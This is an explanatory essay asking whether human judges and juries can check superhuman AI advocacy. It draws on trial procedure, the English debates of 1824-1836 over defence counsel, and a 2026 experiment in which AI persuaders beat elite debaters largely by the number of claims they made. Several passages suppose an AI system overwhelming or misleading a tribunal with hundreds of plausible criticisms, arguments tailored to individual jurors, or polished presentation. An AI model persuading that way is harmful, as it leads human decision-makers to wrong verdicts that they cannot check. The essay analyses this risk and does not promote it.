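# Whether human judges and juries can evaluate superhuman AI advocacy

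## Advocates, judges and juries: what each is trusted to do

In an adversary trial, the opposing sides gather the evidence and argue the case, and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. Courts in the United States, England and other common law countries work this way. Much of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial form, which the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* describes as one where officials compile a single case file and the court plays the largest part in the courtroom. Lawyers call the judge, jury or panel that decides a case the tribunal. In an adversary trial, the tribunal does little until the end, and nearly everything it knows about the dispute comes from one side or the other.

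Artificial intelligence is relevant to this arrangement because language models can now produce legal argument, and some lawyers already rate them highly. Adam Unikowsky compared a leading model with his own performance before the US Supreme Court and concluded that AI, with the right documents, could argue there at least as well as most human advocates. His conclusion is one lawyer's opinion of one argument, and Law Society Journal's *The humanity in justice and the limits of automated advocacy* (2025) disputes it. If such systems do come to out-argue the best human lawyers, judges and jurors will be no cleverer than before. Whether they could still tell a good case from a bad one argued brilliantly depends on what they have to do in a trial.

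### From complaint to verdict

In an invented lawsuit, Ruth Dale sues Halden Chemical, whose factory let an industrial solvent seep into the groundwater. She lived near the factory for eleven years and now has kidney cancer. Halden admits the leak but denies that it made her ill.

Her lawyers begin by filing a complaint, which sets out her injury, how the defendant caused it and what she wants the court to order, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The two sides, not the court, then investigate the case through discovery, in which each must give the other information about its witnesses and documents. Lawyers may also question witnesses under oath before the trial, while a court reporter records every word. Judges encourage the parties to settle at this point, and the parties often do. If Ruth and Halden do not settle, either may ask for a jury. If neither properly does so, the judge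 tries the case alone, under the federal rules reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VI. Trials (Rules 38-53)*. The jury, or the judge sitting without one, decides what happened and is called the fact-finder.

Lawyers first outline the case in opening statements. Nothing they say in these statements counts as evidence, as the Arizona Judicial Branch's *Civil Trial Process* explains for that state's courts. Evidence comes from witnesses and exhibits. Ruth's lawyer questions a witness for her side (direct examination), and then Halden's lawyer questions the same witness (cross-examination), looking for a contradiction, a gap in memory or a motive to distort the truth. Halden then calls its own witnesses and the roles reverse. Ruth's side goes first and last at each step because it has the burden of proof, according to the University of Houston Law Center. Jurors mostly listen. In Arizona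 they may submit written questions but may not question a witness directly, and the lawyers still choose the witnesses and ask most of the questions.

An ordinary witness may speak only from personal knowledge. An expert witness may also give opinions based on training and other people's research. Ruth's lawyers hire an epidemiologist, a scientist who studies how disease spreads through populations, who will testify that the solvent more than doubles the risk of kidney cancer. Halden's lawyers hire another epidemiologist, who will testify that it does not. Each side chose its expert knowing roughly what the expert would say. The judge must find each expert's method reliable before the jury hears the testimony, but experts who contradict each other can both pass.

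To win, Ruth must persuade the jury that Halden is more likely than not responsible, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". (A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.) In a case like hers, applying that standard involves statistics. Suppose that over some period 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people develop the cancer, and 25 in every 10,000 exposed people do. Then 15 of the 25 exposed cases, or 60 percent, are excess cases, and on the simplest reading the solvent more likely than not caused any one of them. But if Halden's expert is right that the exposed group smoked more, and a proper correction lowers the 25 to 18, then the excess is 8 in 18, or 44 percent, and Ruth loses. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the excess share is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. Her case may therefore depend on whether somebody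 adjusted correctly for smoking.

The judge decides questions of law, including which testimony the jury may hear, whether a question to a witness is proper, and what the jurors must find before they can hold Halden liable, while the jury decides the facts and the amount of damages. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York tells jurors in *The Eight Stages of Trial* that even if the judge rules for one side on every objection, they should not take this as a sign of who ought to win. After the closing arguments, the judge instructs the jurors on the law and they retire to deliberate. Under the rule that Counsel Stack reprints, a federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must agree unanimously unless the parties agree otherwise.

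In a civil case, a jury usually returns a general verdict, which names the winner and a sum of money and gives no reasons. The judge may instead require a special verdict, a written finding on each issue of fact (*Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, reprinted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). A federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state findings of fact and conclusions of law. Jurors need not explain their decision to anyone. *Jury Impeachment* (Miller, 2014) sets out the federal rule that, with some exceptions, bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations when a party challenges the verdict. In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule even to a claim that a juror had been dishonest during jury selection.

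The losing side can appeal, but an appeal is mainly a check on the judge. The higher court reads the record, including the transcript and objections, and looks for legal error. It does not hear the witnesses again. If the jurors in Ruth's case believed the wrong expert because he had better slides, the record would not show it.

### Why partisan argument needs a competent listener

Nobody expects lawyers to be balanced. Lord Brougham, an English barrister, gave an extreme version of this view in 1820 when he said that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Counsel*). Modern ethics codes set limits. American defence lawyers, for example, may not argue that testimony is true when they know it is perjury. Within those limits, they may press a weak case as hard as a strong one, keep out damaging evidence where the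 rules allow, and make a truthful witness look unreliable.

The usual defence of this licence is a division of labour. A lawyer who holds back because she privately thinks her client is in the wrong has taken over the job of the judge or jury. Samuel Johnson told Boswell that a lawyer does not know a cause to be good or bad until the judge determines it. The entry fairly treats this as a play on words, since a lawyer can know the facts even though only the judge has the authority to settle them. Without Johnson's argument, the division of labour rests on the practical assumption that the judge or jury will notice what the advocates leave out or embellish.

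In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. New York* (1975), the majority said that American criminal justice rests on the premise that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" best promotes correct verdicts. A judge sitting without a jury in an attempted robbery trial had refused to hear the defence lawyer's closing argument and found the defendant guilty. The Supreme Court held that a total refusal of closing argument denied the defendant the assistance of counsel. It noted that the lawyer might have pointed out a conflict in the testimony. The alleged victim had testified that he and the arresting officer came across the defendant together at about 6:45 in the evening. The officer had testified that the two of them separated at about 6:30, and that he next saw the defendant and the victim, on opposite sides of a street, roughly an hour later. The trial had been interrupted for more than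 two days, so the judge's memory may have dimmed, and the majority observed that judicial training does not make memory or reasoning infallible.

A lawyer has a motive to look for contradictions in the other side's case, and when the lawyer points one out, the judge can confirm it in the notes. Finding the flaw takes effort, but checking it takes a minute, so the judge does not have to trust the lawyer, however biased. Partisan advocacy can serve the truth as long as checking a flaw is much easier than finding it. If checking becomes as hard as finding, judges and juries have to rely on something other than their own checking.

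The legal philosopher Lon Fuller reached a related conclusion by another route. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that the essence of adjudication is how the affected parties take part: they present proofs and reasoned arguments, and an institution guarantees that somebody attends to them. Unlike a vote, which counts whatever the voter's reasons, an argument has no guaranteed weight, so Fuller wrote that a decision that made no pretence to rationality would turn the whole proceeding into a farce. He used this to ask which tasks courts should not take on. His examples were tangled problems, such as dividing a collection of paintings between two museums when each allocation changes how much a museum wants the rest, which leaves neither side a clear issue to argue. Fuller did not consider disputes with clear issues but arguments beyond the judge's grasp. His test,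 whether taking part through proofs and arguments keeps its meaning, would seem to make those disputes unsuitable for courts as well.

Lawyers from other legal cultures have doubted that a contest between zealous partisans is the best way to find the truth, and Roscoe Pound attacked the "sporting theory of justice" early in the twentieth century. According to *Adversary System*, defenders of the adversarial system reply that a judge who runs the inquiry cannot keep an open mind and lacks the incentive to investigate thoroughly. That reply concerns the tribunal's neutrality and takes for granted that the tribunal can follow the argument.

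### Four ways to out-argue a tribunal

Superhuman advocacy is argument for one side that surpasses the work of the best human advocates in volume, difficulty, tailoring or presentation. An AI system could have one of these advantages without the others, and each interferes with a different part of the tribunal's checking.

Volume means more claims than anyone can check. Suppose Halden's system reads every study of the solvent and produces nine hundred distinct criticisms, each plausible and with a citation. The criticisms don't have to be clever. If a careful reader needs an hour for each, checking them all would take more than twenty-two working weeks. The majority in *Herring* confirmed that judges may hold closing argument to a reasonable time and stop it when it becomes repetitive. These powers work less well against nine hundred different points than against one point repeated, especially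 if the points arrive in written filings before the trial.

A difficult argument is one that the tribunal cannot follow, however much time it has. Halden's system might make a single objection, that the way Ruth's expert corrected for smoking introduces its own bias, and proving it might require statistics that most epidemiologists never learned. Judges face this problem as well as jurors. *AI in the Courtroom* reports a warning from James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, that in a complex field such as commercial law an AI system could misread a statute plausibly enough to persuade a generalist judge. The article gives no case of this happening. The tribunal may equally reject a difficult but correct argument because it sounds like sophistry.

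Tailoring means fitting an argument to one listener. Good trial lawyers already do this, and the Law Society Journal attributes the skill of judging which arguments will resonate with a particular bench to years or decades of practice. An AI system with enough information about the jurors might do it without that experience, stressing corporate secrecy for one juror and sloppy laboratory work for another who used to be a technician. Some tailoring is only good explanation, since people follow an unfamiliar idea more easily through a familiar one. Tailoring does harm when an argument succeeds because it suits the listener and would have succeeded equally well on bad evidence. Jury trials offer some protection because lawyers address all the jurors at once in open court, and a line aimed at one may put off another. A judge who sits alone and has published hundreds of opinions is easier to target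 than a jury.

Presentation covers the signs of quality without the substance. *Counsel* repeats an Athenian story about the trial of the courtesan Phryne for impiety, in which her advocate Hyperides saw that his speech had failed, bared her breasts to the jury and won an acquittal. Modern signs include fluency, steady confidence under questioning, clean charts and correctly formatted citations. Unikowsky's case for AI advocates relies partly on such signs, particularly speed and composure, and the Law Society Journal responds that speed is not itself a legal virtue. Grimmelmann argues more generally that persuasive delivery is not a proxy for correctness. Among human lawyers it may have been a rough one, because a polished brief took work, and a lawyer who had done the work had probably checked the cases. An AI system can produce the same polish with almost no effort, and courts have already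 sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-written briefs citing nonexistent cases.

Volume and presentation require only cheap production, not great intelligence, so they are likely to cause problems for courts first. Experiments are needed to measure how persuasive current systems are.

### Unequal advocates and an outclassed tribunal

People often raise two different worries together. One is that the advocates are unequal, as when Halden has the superhuman system and Ruth has an overworked lawyer. The other is that the tribunal is outclassed, as when Ruth and Halden have equally good systems but nobody on the jury can follow either.

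Inequality between advocates is an old problem that AI gives a new form. *Counsel* reports that three-quarters of American criminal defendants are too poor to hire a lawyer and are represented by either overworked public defenders or private lawyers on very low fees. *Adversary System* describes two remedies. The weaker side can get a better advocate, or the judge can step in to correct the imbalance, though people disagree about how far a judge can go before the lawyers lose their incentive to fight. Cheap AI might make the first remedy easier than ever, which would be a real gain for someone in Ruth's position.

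Giving Ruth her own system does not help an outclassed tribunal and may make its task harder. Each of Halden's nine hundred criticisms now has a rebuttal, so the jury has eighteen hundred documents to weigh. The contest is fair between the parties, but the verdict may still depend on which expert seemed more at ease.

The hopeful view, as in *Herring*, is that greater skill on both sides helps whoever has to decide. Ruth's system may be able to go through the nine hundred criticisms, find that the most damaging one rests on a study that counted the same patients twice, and direct the jurors to the page, where they can check it for themselves. It would then do for them what the defence lawyer could have done for the judge on Staten Island. This doesn't work for errors that can't be shown briefly, where the rebuttal is as hard to follow as the claim. Nobody can work out from first principles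 how many of the important errors are of that kind.

Mock trials with volunteer jurors can distinguish the two problems. In the first test, Ruth and Halden swap advocates while the evidence stays the same. If the verdict follows the better advocate, skill is deciding the case. In the second, both sides have the same excellent advocate, and twenty juries hear the case on evidence that specialists regard as clear. If ten juries find for Ruth and ten for Halden, equal advocates have not been enough to produce reliable verdicts.

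## English fears that defence lawyers would overpower juries

In England, people accused of felony had to answer the evidence without a lawyer's help until the eighteenth century, and no lawyer could make a speech to the jury for them until 1836. Felonies included murder, rape, arson, robbery and virtually all theft, according to Beattie's *Scales of Justice* (1991), and nearly all of them carried the death penalty. Between 1824 and 1836, Parliament debated lifting the ban on these speeches, and much of the debate was about whether jurors could resist a clever speech.

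### Reasons for the ban

Larson (2023) explains in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* that a lawyer could argue a point of law for an accused felon but could not question witnesses or address the jury. Being allowed to argue points of law seldom helped the accused. The historian J.S. Cockburn surveyed more than 5,000 indictments from 1558 to 1625 and found only six trials delayed by an objection to the indictment's legal form. Nobody is sure how the ban on other help from lawyers began, but it was a settled rule by the sixteenth century, and lawyers continued to offer reasons for it.

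The early seventeenth-century judge Sir Edward Coke held that the evidence in a felony case ought to be too clear to contradict. Lord Nottingham adopted this standard when he presided over Lord Cornwallis's murder trial, saying the proof must be plain enough to leave "all the counsel in the world" without an answer. A judge at another trial said, "It is called evidence, because it is evident." By this standard, courts should convict only when no argument could have helped the defendant. But a court that bars defence counsel cannot check whether it has met that standard, because it never hears the answer counsel would have given.

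William Hawkins gave a different reason in a treatise of 1721. He wrote that anyone of ordinary understanding could speak about the facts, and that an honest defence needed "no manner of Skill". He thought an innocent man's artless behaviour would move the jury more than a lawyer's eloquence, while a guilty man's words, gestures and face would help to reveal his guilt. In his view, a lawyer did harm by hiding evidence that the jury would otherwise have seen.

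Later writers have mostly ridiculed this view. Lemmings (2005), in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*, thinks the ridicule somewhat anachronistic because the jurors Hawkins had in mind, unlike modern ones, sat on many cases, interrupted witnesses, talked informally with the judge and sometimes knew the people involved. In a 1732 robbery trial at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, a witness vouched for the victim's honesty. A juror then described his own dealings with the victim, which suggested that neither the victim nor the witness could be trusted, and the jury acquitted. Such jurors had some basis for judging character, though we don't know how often they judged it correctly.

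The last defence of the ban was that the judge acted as the prisoner's counsel. In the House of Commons in 1824, the reformer George Lamb pointed out that the judge never spoke to the prisoner in private and knew only what the prosecution's papers told him. Lamb's examples, recorded in the parliamentary debates (Hansard), show that judges also disagreed about what the duty involved. In a child murder case, one judge refused to let the prosecutor ask a forgotten question, and the accused woman went free although, in Lamb's view, nobody doubted her guilt. Under Elizabeth I, the Puritan minister Udall asked his judge how many jurors he could challenge, and the judge replied that he was there to judge Udall, not to give him counsel.

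### Lawyers who could question but not speak

Parliament first relaxed the restrictions on defence counsel in 1696, after a run of notorious prosecutions under Charles II and James II had come to look like miscarriages of justice. The Treason Trials Act let people accused of high treason have a full defence by counsel, including speeches to the jury. Defence lawyers also appeared in trials for misdemeanours, which were lesser crimes. Only people accused of felonies, which ranked between treason and misdemeanours, had to speak for themselves.

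In the 1730s, without any new statute, judges began letting defence lawyers question witnesses in felony trials. The legal historian John Langbein gives the leading explanation in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003). Rewards for convictions had attracted thief-takers and shady solicitors who invented evidence and coached witnesses, and government departments had begun to hire professional prosecutors. Langbein conjectures that judges thought the prosecution was gaining an advantage and let in defence lawyers to restore the balance. Pennsylvania had given accused felons a right to counsel in 1701, a generation before English judges made this change. Larson suggests that Americans studying law in London may have spread word of it, but admits that direct proof is lacking.

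Beattie concentrates on a later surge in the use of defence lawyers in the 1780s, when the young barrister William Garrow made aggressive cross-examination famous. Garrow appeared in about a thousand reported cases between 1783 and 1793, roughly three-quarters of them for the defence. Beattie considers it plausible that thief-takers contributed to this surge too. Even then, most prisoners had no lawyer. For 1782, Beattie counts 12.8 percent of Old Bailey defendants with counsel, while the historian Stephan Landsman gets 26 percent by leaving out cases whose printed reports omit the testimony.

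The three historians differ mainly in what they think the lawyers changed. Langbein credits them with much of what now protects a defendant, namely the prosecution's burden of proof, the rules excluding unreliable evidence and a right to silence that people could use in practice. Lemmings accepts most of this account but emphasizes that ordinary people lost their voice. By the 1820s, lawyers had selected and prepared the witnesses, the defendant said little, and jurors had become "passive spectators" who voted at the end. Hawkins's method of judging guilt from the prisoner's manner could not work on a prisoner who kept quiet. When Garrow defended a coachman accused of stealing a harness from his former employer in 1790, he called no witnesses and told his client to say nothing, and the judge directed an acquittal.

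Lawyers also got round what was left of the ban by addressing the judge with arguments meant for the jury. In 1784, after a defence lawyer made a speech to the bench, Garrow, who was prosecuting, told the judge that "all arguments of this sort are addressed to the Jury". Thomas Denman, later Lord Chief Justice, told the Commons about an Irish barrister who was asked by the judge whether he was addressing the court or the jury. The barrister said he was addressing the court, and added, "but I hope the jury will hear me".

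### The debates of 1824 to 1836

The 1824 debate began when Lamb presented a petition from men who had served as jurors at the Old Bailey. They wrote that the prosecution's opening statement too often left a worse impression of the prisoner than the evidence alone could have, and that it was painful to hear the judge announce that the prisoner's counsel could not answer that statement. They asked Parliament to allow accused felons the full benefit of counsel.

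These experienced listeners did not trust themselves to discount a one-sided speech. Stephen Lushington, a lawyer and MP, illustrated the danger with the murder trial of a man named Patch, in which the evidence was circumstantial. The prosecutor spoke for an hour and twenty minutes, fitting small facts together into a whole without playing on anyone's passions, and people in court called it one of his "hanging speeches". Patch then had to rebut it himself, without preparation. Lushington reckoned that fewer than one prisoner in five thousand could have done so.

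Opponents of defence speeches agreed that speeches move juries, but saw this as a reason to oppose them. John North, an Irish barrister, argued that honour and regard for their colleagues' opinion restrained prosecutors, but that a defence lawyer would feel bound to try everything. Since verdicts had to be unanimous, the defence lawyer needed to confuse only the weakest of the twelve jurors, and could spend hours enlarging "the little speck on the disk of understanding" until it eclipsed the man's reason. Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, repeated the point in 1826, saying that Scotland could safely allow defence speeches because eight jurors out of fifteen were enough to convict there.

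The Attorney-General, Sir John Copley, foresaw a "war of wit, ingenuity and eloquence" that prisoners would usually lose, because prosecutors would hire the most experienced barristers first. According to Hansard for 1826, he also expected people to attribute verdicts to a brilliant reply instead of the evidence. His most concrete objection was that giving lawyers speeches could keep evidence from the jury. In civil cases, the other side gained a final speech if the defence called witnesses, and Copley admitted that he had often declined to call any, against his clients' earnest wishes, to avoid this. He and North also said that the judge would have to answer a misleading defence speech, and might end up arguing for a conviction.

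The Solicitor-General said he would sooner silence the prosecution's lawyers than give the defence a speech, which would have met the jurors' complaint. The reformers wanted lawyers for both the prosecution and the defence to speak. Sir James Mackintosh argued that under the existing rule, acquittal depended on the prisoner's own talent, so an innocent prisoner who spoke badly might hang while a guilty one who spoke well escaped. Both sides of the debate cited John Thurtell, a recently executed murderer whose speech in his own defence had been widely admired. Hawkins had expected a guilty man's manner to give him away, but Thurtell's had charmed the public, although it didn't save him. The Commons refused leave to bring in the bill by 80 votes to 50.

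Twelve years later Copley, now Lord Lyndhurst, moved the bill in the House of Lords. He said that he had opposed a similar bill in 1826 but that, after further inquiry and service as a judge, he thought his old fears exaggerated. He had heard animated speeches in misdemeanour trials, and Hansard records him saying that the jurors "sat as calm spectators". Lawyers addressed juries for accused felons in Scotland, the colonies and the United States, and he had found no complaints about the results. He also said that a judge who had to sum up from his notes immediately after a long trial was sure to omit something that a defence lawyer would have pointed out. If the lawyer misstated a fact, he argued, the judge could calmly take the jury back to those notes.

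Lord Wynford gave the example of a man he had tried for a murder at Melton Mowbray, in Leicestershire. A woman testified that the prisoner left Barnsley, in Yorkshire, on a day that gave him just enough time to commit the murder, and the jury convicted him. Soon afterwards, the man's attorney told Wynford that she had the right day but the wrong week, and his employer's books showed him at work in Barnsley on the day in question. Wynford thought a speech by counsel would have helped greatly. But the books showed the mistake more clearly than any speech could have, so the case is better evidence for giving prisoners someone to investigate than for giving them counsel to address the jury.

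Lord Wharncliffe was the most stubborn opponent. As reported in Hansard for July 1836, he predicted that wrong verdicts would become more common and that uncertain convictions would encourage crime. He asserted that juries in misdemeanour trials, where counsel did speak, made as many mistakes as juries in felony trials, but neither side had counted the mistakes. Lyndhurst's witnesses from abroad had reported that letting counsel speak caused no inconvenience, but this described how smoothly courts ran and was little evidence of whether juries reached the truth.

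His better answer to Wharncliffe was that eloquence could do no harm if courts really did convict only on evidence so clear that no lawyer could answer it. If they were instead convicting on slight presumptions and a bare balance of evidence, the defence lawyer ought to succeed. Either way, Coke's reason for the ban supported lifting it. Parliament passed the Prisoners' Counsel Act that year, leaving out a clause that would have let the defence answer the prosecution's reply.

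### After the Act

The share of Old Bailey felony defendants with counsel barely changed, from 26 percent in 1830 to 25.3 percent in 1840, two sample years that Beattie picked at random. Prosecutors' use of counsel fell from 8 percent to 4.3 percent, so in 1840 lawyers could have faced each other in at most 4.3 percent of the 2,688 cases, or about 115 trials. Lord Abinger, a senior judge, had told the Lords that many prisoners would still be unable to pay for a lawyer. Wynford had worried that the courts would need many more judges, since he had once faced 240 prisoners at a single assize. But three in four Old Bailey defendants still had no lawyer, so defence speeches cannot have made most trials there longer.

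These figures are counts of lawyers, not verdicts, so they don't show whether more of the guilty escaped or fewer of the innocent hanged. Even a change in the acquittal rate would be hard to interpret, because Parliament was cutting the number of capital crimes in the same years, which may have made jurors more willing to convict. Professional police were also taking over much of the work of prosecuting, as Bentley (1993) describes in *Trial on Indictment in Nineteenth Century England*.

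Langbein's later criticism of the lawyers partly resembles Copley's early one. He argued that putting partisans in charge of the evidence gave them reasons to coach witnesses, conceal unhelpful facts and mislead in cross-examination, and that the system favoured whoever could pay. He compared it unfavourably with continental trials, in which judges lead the search for evidence. Copley's confession about the witnesses he did not call is an advocate's own evidence for this criticism. By Langbein's own account, however, English judges let the lawyers in because perjured evidence was already convicting innocent people, so even if lawyers made the truth harder to find, the older trials were not reliably accurate either.

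### How far the comparison with AI goes

The jurors' complaint applies most directly to AI advocacy. They objected to hearing one skilled speech with no reply, and a jury would be in the same position if only one party had the help of a superhuman system. How much an unequal contest changes verdicts is a question for modern experiments. The history also suggests that lawyers would get around a partial ban. Barristers forbidden to address the jury reached it through their objections, and a rule against AI systems speaking in court would not stop a human lawyer from delivering a closing argument learned from one.

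Lyndhurst's argument applies less well to AI advocates. It assumes that clear evidence stays clear whatever an advocate says about it. That was reasonable for a theft or a stabbing, since jurors knew as much about the subject as the barristers did. It would fail if a system could produce a convincing answer to any evidence, because jurors could no longer take a good answer as a sign that the evidence was weak. In Ruth Dale's lawsuit against Halden Chemical, the experts' dispute about how to correct for smoking is already far from the jurors' experience.

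The reformers also relied on judges to recognise when counsel was misleading the jury. Lyndhurst, Denman and Garrow had all been leading advocates before they became judges, and they knew the tricks. A judge at Manchester once interrupted a speech by James Scarlett, the future Lord Abinger, because he thought it was likely to leave the wrong impression. No judge will have experience of being a superhuman advocate, and a judge who cannot follow an argument will not know when to interrupt.

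North trusted prosecutors to show restraint because they cared what other barristers thought of them, and Abinger expected that no lawyer of any discretion would assert the innocence of a plainly guilty client. An AI system has no colleagues to face, but the lawyer who uses it does, and courts can punish that lawyer for a false citation or a misquoted record. However, professional rules of this kind depend on lawyers understanding what they put their names to, and a lawyer whose system has produced a statistical argument she doesn't understand can vouch for very little of it.

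## How persuasive AI advocates are, in experiments and in legal work

In the 1830s, Lyndhurst and Wharncliffe disagreed about whether eloquence led juries astray, but neither could measure its effect. Researchers now measure persuasion by asking people what they think, having someone argue with them, and then asking again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on AI. The first systems were no more persuasive than human communicators on average, and one that competed against professional debaters could not match their rhetoric. Later chatbots shifted voters' preferences, talked people into and out of conspiracy theories, and in some experiments were at least as persuasive as online workers. Hackenburg and seven co-authors, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments to see how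 AI would do against people who persuade for a living or compete at it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, collecting 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. Software matched people at random with a human or an AI system, and nobody told them which. A separate group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change caused by taking part alone. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

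The AI systems moved listeners by about 13 points on this scale. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a four-round tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

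To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the ten policy positions, gave them three weeks' notice, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI, and the best of them could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments outperformed the average AI system. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

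The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. With it they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they moved listeners only one point further than before, which could be chance. Compared with the AI systems in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed by 4.1 afterwards. (The table gives a smaller gap for the uncoached debaters because it compares them with the AI systems from all three experiments.)

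The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change people's actions as well as their opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Returning a verdict is also an action, but jurors who award damages don't give up their own money.

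The researchers surveyed everyone again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on a new donation. This decay matters a great deal for an election campaign that starts a year early, but it would do little to help the losing party in a trial, because jurors usually vote soon after closing arguments and aren't asked again months later.

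### Why more claims persuaded more people

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to type each reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words. To test how much speed and length mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and made them wait about a minute and a half before answering. These constrained systems lost their lead and moved listeners as far as the coached debaters did, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Shorter conversations don't explain the drop, because listeners talked to the constrained systems for as many turns as to the unconstrained ones.

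Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of factual claims it made. They used software to identify every checkable claim and check it by searching the web. An unconstrained system made about 37 such claims per conversation, and a constrained one made about 12. The number of claims per conversation, or claim density, accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average persuasiveness between the thirteen groups in the first two experiments. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. After adjusting for claim density, they found that the AI's advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from zero. Listeners' ratings fit this account. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, about twice as much as it lowered their enjoyment or their sense that it understood them.

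However, the experiment did not vary the number of claims alone. The constraint also cut the length and speed of the AI's messages, and long, fast messages may leave a listener less time to think of objections. The debaters' results don't quite fit an explanation based on the number of claims either. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies about three claims before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The constrained AI made 12 claims but did no better than the debaters. In the relationship the researchers fitted, tripling the number of claims brings roughly the same gain from any starting point, and on the published averages 12 claims should have beaten five by about two points. That is only slightly more than the margin of error, so the tie may be chance, or the debaters may have got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing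 them better or by listening.

The researchers also cannot say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility would be the most troubling in court, because the nine hundred criticisms that Halden Chemical's system wrote about Ruth Dale's evidence could then persuade a juror who had read none of them.

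Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. With 37 claims in fourteen minutes, listeners had about 23 seconds per claim, so even a suspicious listener had no real chance to check them.

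### What a court has that the chats did not

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that humans might do better in courtrooms than they did in text, because a speaker's rapport and standing may count for more face to face. They add that two recent studies found little or no gain from using video instead of text or from listening sympathetically on a video call. A trial also differs from an online chat in many ways besides the medium, and not all of those differences protect the tribunal.

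The debaters had trained for years to take apart an opponent's case, but they had no opponent in these conversations. The experiment's results therefore apply most directly to a skilled speech with no reply, which is what the Old Bailey jurors complained about in 1824. In a trial, Ruth's lawyer would answer Halden's claims.

The persuaders could also assert whatever they liked, whereas a lawyer's closing argument has to rest on evidence that the judge has admitted. Halden's system could not simply tell the jury that the exposed group smoked more. An epidemiologist would have to testify to it under oath and face cross-examination. These rules should catch many of the inaccuracies that listeners in the chats missed. They do less about accurate claims that a lawyer has selected to mislead, and persuasion in the chats rose with the number of claims.

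Participants had no duty to get the answer right. Many already had opinions about the policies, and they faced no consequences for changing their minds for a bad reason. Jurors swear to decide on the evidence, and some take this very seriously. But courts look for jurors who know little about the case, and neutrality and ignorance of the dispute may make people easier to persuade. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of an issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th.

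Each participant in the experiments decided alone, while jurors deliberate, so a juror who notices that a figure is wrong can point it out to the others. But the participants could question the persuader, and jurors mostly cannot question anyone.

Courts also limit the length of briefs and speeches, so they look more like the constrained condition, in which AI only tied with the debaters. But that condition's pace of 54 words in 95 seconds is only 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. A lawyer who read out a closing argument written by AI would get through claims much faster than the debaters typed them. The constrained systems also packed their claims more tightly. On the published averages, the limit cut the words in a conversation by about four-fifths but the claims by only about two-thirds.

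The experiments measure how much people changed their views on policy questions, which have no agreed answers to show whether the change was in the right direction. By contrast, specialists can settle, at least in principle, whether Ruth's expert adjusted correctly for smoking. To learn whether AI advocacy produces wrong verdicts, researchers would need to test it on disputes like that one, where they already know the answer.

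### A simulated Supreme Court argument

The claim that AI could outperform most human advocates in the US Supreme Court comes from an experiment that Unikowsky carried out in July 2025 and described in *Automating oral argument*. He had argued a civil rights case, *Williams v. Reed*, before the Court the previous October. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some tips on arguing before the Court, and asked it to answer the questions that the justices had asked him. He then had a synthetic voice based on his own read the answers, and spliced them into the Court's recording.

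Unikowsky found that Claude answered clearly and responsively, without stumbling. He thought it missed the point of a few questions, but it also made several arguments that had not occurred to him. He had won the real case, and he told Law360 that many of Claude's answers were "as good or better than mine" (*Top Supreme Court Atty Touts AI Version Of Own Argument*, 2025).

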